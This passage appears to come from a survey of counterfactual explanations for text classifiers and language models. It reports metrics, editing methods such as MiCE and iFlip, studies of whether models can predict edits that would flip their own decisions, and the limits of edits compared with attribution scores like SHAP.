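Ross and colleagues used three measures that are still common. The *flip rate* is the share of texts for which the edit produces the intended decision. Size is the number of words inserted, deleted or replaced, divided by the length of the original. For fluency, they compared how well a language model predicts the words of the edited and original texts, where a ratio of 1 means that the two are equally natural. MiCE's results with RoBERTa classifiers were:

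| Task | Flip rate | Size of edit | Fluency ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Film reviews | 100% | 17% | 0.98 |
| Newsgroup topics | 99% | 26% | 0.97 |
| Reading comprehension | 92% | 33% | 0.98 |

Editing 17% of an average film review changes about 40 tokens, which is a lot to read as the explanation for one decision.

Later studies also measure how close the original and edited texts are in meaning. They convert each text to an embedding and calculate the cosine similarity of the two embeddings, which is 1 when they point in the same direction.

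Each measure can mislead by itself. Replacing a whole negative review with "Great film" would flip the decision and still be fluent, so only the measures of size and meaning would reveal the problem. When Kalyvas and colleagues had Llama 3.1 70B edit film reviews to reverse their sentiment, its decision changed 82% of the time, yet the average similarity to the originals was 0.97. Such high similarity shows that the two texts share most of their content, but the edit may still have changed more than the decisive fact.

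### Edits written by current language models

Current language models can write an edit from a plain instruction, but the first attempt often fails to change the decision. *iFlip* (Wang, Wang and Feldhus, 2026) therefore uses repeated attempts. One model writes an edit, and the model being explained classifies the edited text. If the decision stays the same, the first model receives feedback and revises the edit. The process stops as soon as the decision changes, because further revision sometimes changed it back.

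The table compares a single request with iFlip. Llama 3.3 70B wrote the edits and used its own written criticism as feedback. The model being explained was BERT.

| Task | Flip rate, one request | Flip rate, iFlip | Similarity, one request | Similarity, iFlip |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Film reviews | 92% | 99.6% | 0.87 | 0.90 |
| News topics | 42% | 90% | 0.71 | 0.53 |
| Sentence pairs, editing the first | 40% | 57% | 0.90 | 0.82 |
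| Sentence pairs, editing the second | 53% | 68% | 0.93 | 0.86 |

The gain on news came with much larger edits. Turning a sports story into a business story can mean rewriting nearly all of it, and a reader learns little from seeing the label change when most of the article has changed too.

Wang and colleagues also tried giving the editor a list of important words from SHAP, LIME, AttnLRP or gradients. With a 7-billion-parameter editor, the flip rate on news was 74% without a list, 80% with SHAP's top words and 79% with random words. When the editor changed the first sentence of a pair, the flip rate was 67% with random words and 59% with SHAP's. Wang and colleagues suggest that the editor often rephrases whole sentences instead of keeping to the listed words.

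An edit based on wrong attributions can still be valid, because it only counts if it changes the explained model's prediction. The errors are more likely to make the edit too large, or to place it in the wrong paragraph when a smaller edit elsewhere would have worked. When Ross and colleagues masked random spans instead of those with large gradients, MiCE still flipped the prediction for every film review, but the average edit grew from 17% to 26% of the words.

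Legal texts need stricter instructions. *PROSE* (2026) has DeepSeek-V4-Flash rewrite the facts of a criminal case so that one condition for the charge no longer holds. A version that adds self-defence, for example, must fit the original people and order of events, and the text can't include giveaways such as "not guilty". The same model reviews each result and can request up to two rewrites, so it may approve its own mistakes.

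### Models that edit for their own decisions

Users can also ask a language model what edit to the text would have changed its decision. The model's answer is a prediction of its own behaviour, which users can test by submitting the edited text in a new conversation.

Testing the edit in a new conversation is essential. *Can LLMs Explain Themselves Counterfactually?* (Dehghanighobadi, Fischer and Zafar, 2025) tested seven models on six datasets. On single-sentence film reviews, 42% to 99% of the models' edits led to the intended decision. On school maths problems, which the model had to change so that its answer would be a given number, only 0% to 13% did. When the earlier conversation stayed in view, the range for maths rose to 17% to 86%, presumably because that conversation contained the intended answer.

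Mayne, Kearns and colleagues (2025), in *LLMs Don't Know Their Own Decision Boundaries*, also measured whether such edits were as small as possible. They used descriptions of only two to four facts, such as a person's age and education, and ran seven models on every combination to find the smallest edit that would change each decision. When they asked the models only for a counterfactual, the edits nearly always changed the decision, but only 2.9% were the smallest possible. When asked to raise a house's predicted price above $1.5 million, OpenAI's o3 set the size, number of rooms and number of floors to their maximums in 46% of cases.

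When Mayne and colleagues asked for the smallest edit, the models made edits that were too small to change their decisions. The share of edits that worked on the income task fell from 97% to 36%, although 14.9% of edits across all three tasks were now the smallest possible. The researchers read 30 reasoning transcripts from one model and found no explicit attempt by the model to predict its own decision. Telling it to make one raised its success rate only from 21% to 23%.

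Kalyvas and colleagues found a clearer benefit from larger models. Across ten Llama and Qwen models tested on film reviews and sentence pairs, the flip rate rose by about 12 percentage points with each doubling in model size. On film reviews, it rose from 4% for the smallest Llama to 89% for the largest. Mayne and colleagues saw no clear link between general ability and success, but they required edits to be both valid and minimal. Kalyvas and colleagues couldn't determine the smallest edit that would change a decision on free text, so their results show that larger models are more reliable at changing their own decisions, but not that they can find the smallest edit that does so.

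Asking each model to list the words behind its decision and then change only those words usually produced smaller edits that overlapped more with the evidence people had marked. But in 9 of 20 settings, including all six with the three largest Qwen models, these edits changed the model's decision less often than edits from a plain request. They looked more sensible to people but were not reliably better at predicting the model's behaviour.

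Medical questions were harder. Across six models and 150 exam questions, Deb Purkayastha and colleagues counted only 228 valid edits out of 900 (25.3%). Another 385 left the answer unchanged, 175 changed too much, and 104 only restated the target answer. A model's accuracy on the original questions was a poor predictor of whether its edits were valid. A 32-billion-parameter DeepSeek model answered 82% of the questions correctly, but only 10% of its edits were valid. The target was always the first other option on the list, so some targets may have been impossible to reach with a small edit. Language models, not clinicians, judged whether the edits were plausible.

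None of these studies tested the strongest models of late 2026, which may do better. But a user can check a particular edit with one model call, so they don't have to rely on an average success rate.

### One decision, several edits

In the heparin question, doubling the target concentration or the volume of distribution would also give 3,000 units. MedGemma's edit is therefore one of at least three that would work, and a reader who sees only that one may wrongly conclude that weight mattered most.

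Ross and colleagues compared MiCE's edits with human edits that flipped the classifier's decision on 76 film reviews. On average, people changed 15% of the words and MiCE changed 18%. But MiCE changed only 30% of the words that people had changed, so the two sets of edits were mostly in different parts of the review.

The editor's biases influence which edit the user sees. Wu and colleagues found that Polyjuice is slightly biased toward negative words in some contexts. In edits meant to raise a person's predicted income above $50,000, Llama 3.3 70B often chose an age between 30 and 50 and a bachelor's degree. Generating several edits, preferably with different editors, makes it easier to distinguish such biases from the behaviour of the explained model.

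An edit may also change several things at once. Suppose a model grants a refund for a kettle that arrived with a cracked lid, which the customer reported the next day. An editor changes "cracked" to "scratched" and "the next day" to "a month later", and the model refuses the refund. Undoing one change at a time shows which was responsible (the results are invented):

| Damage | Reported | Decision |
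|---|---|---|
| Cracked | The next day | Refund |
| Scratched | The next day | Refund |
| Cracked | A month later | No refund |
| Scratched | A month later | No refund |

Editing the mention of the delay was enough to change the prediction, and editing the mention of the damage made no difference. With 40 changes there are about a trillion combinations, but the user can undo the changes one by one, reapplying any that turn out to be necessary, until no single change can be undone without losing the new prediction. The result may not be the smallest possible edit, because undoing two of the remaining changes together might still preserve the new prediction.

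### Repeated facts in long documents

The heparin question gives the man's weight in both kilograms and pounds, so MedGemma had to change two numbers to keep the text consistent. If a long document has ten redundant passages, the editor has to change all ten, and a search may show no progress until the tenth change. There are about 75 billion ways to choose ten paragraphs out of 60.

Wang and colleagues found a small version of this problem in news articles. The methods they compared with iFlip often changed only some mentions of a name, and the decision stayed the same. Repeated attempts helped complete the edit.

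*DeVisE* (2025) changes one item at a time in a hospital admission note, such as the patient's age or a vital sign, and uses a file-comparison program to confirm that nothing else changed. Any change in the model's output can then be attributed to that edit, but the edited note can contradict itself. If the edit lowers the pulse from 124 to 70 but a later sentence still mentions a rapid heartbeat, the model may rely on the later sentence.

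*Improving Clinical Diagnosis with Counterfactual Multi-Agent Reasoning* (2026) instead instructs a language model to find a group of facts that together support a diagnosis and change only those. This handles repeated or joint evidence better. A successful edit shows that the group mattered, but the user has to undo the changes separately to find out which were necessary.

An editor can also leave the repeated passages unchanged. Adding "Nothing in this contract entitles the customer to a refund" might reverse a decision while leaving ten statements about refunds in place. The edit would be small and valid, but it wouldn't show which of the ten statements the model had used. To study the existing evidence, the user should rule out such additions, find every statement of the fact and change them all in the same way.

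### What an edit adds to a score

Wu and colleagues studied a model that decides whether two questions have the same meaning. It was 98.2% confident that two questions about helping a friend with depression were duplicates. SHAP gave "friend" in the second question a low score, yet changing it to "woman" reversed the decision. SHAP gave "in depression" a high score, but replacing it with "suicidal" left the decision unchanged. These results don't contradict each other, because SHAP measured the effect of masking a word, while the edits measured the effect of replacing it with a particular word.

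Readers who see only SHAP scores can easily miss how a model responds to edits. Thirteen graduate students with experience in model explanation studied the scores and tried their own edits. They then predicted the model's decisions on edits that Wu and colleagues had chosen because the results were surprising given the scores. The students were wrong 45% of the time, close to guessing. Because of how the edits were chosen, the study tests only the worst cases, but the result supports showing a few surprising edits next to the scores.

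Edits are the better choice when someone asks what a customer would have had to write to get a refund, or whether a detail that should be irrelevant can change the decision. They can't show how much each paragraph contributed or which of several repeated statements the model used. If an editor finds no edit that changes the decision, one may still exist. Edits also don't reveal causes in the real world. If lowering a patient's blood pressure in a note changes the predicted risk of heart disease, that shows how the model behaves, but a doctor needs other evidence to know whether treatment would help.

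Readers may also mistake the edit for new information. *If it didn't happen, why would I change my decision?* (2022) describes judges who saw counterfactual explanations of a risk assessment for defendants. At first, they almost always treated the hypothetical changes as real and updated their decisions. One judge, shown a version with one missed court date instead of two, asked whether that was now the case to consider. An explanation should therefore show the original text beside the edit, mark every change, and clearly label the edit as hypothetical.
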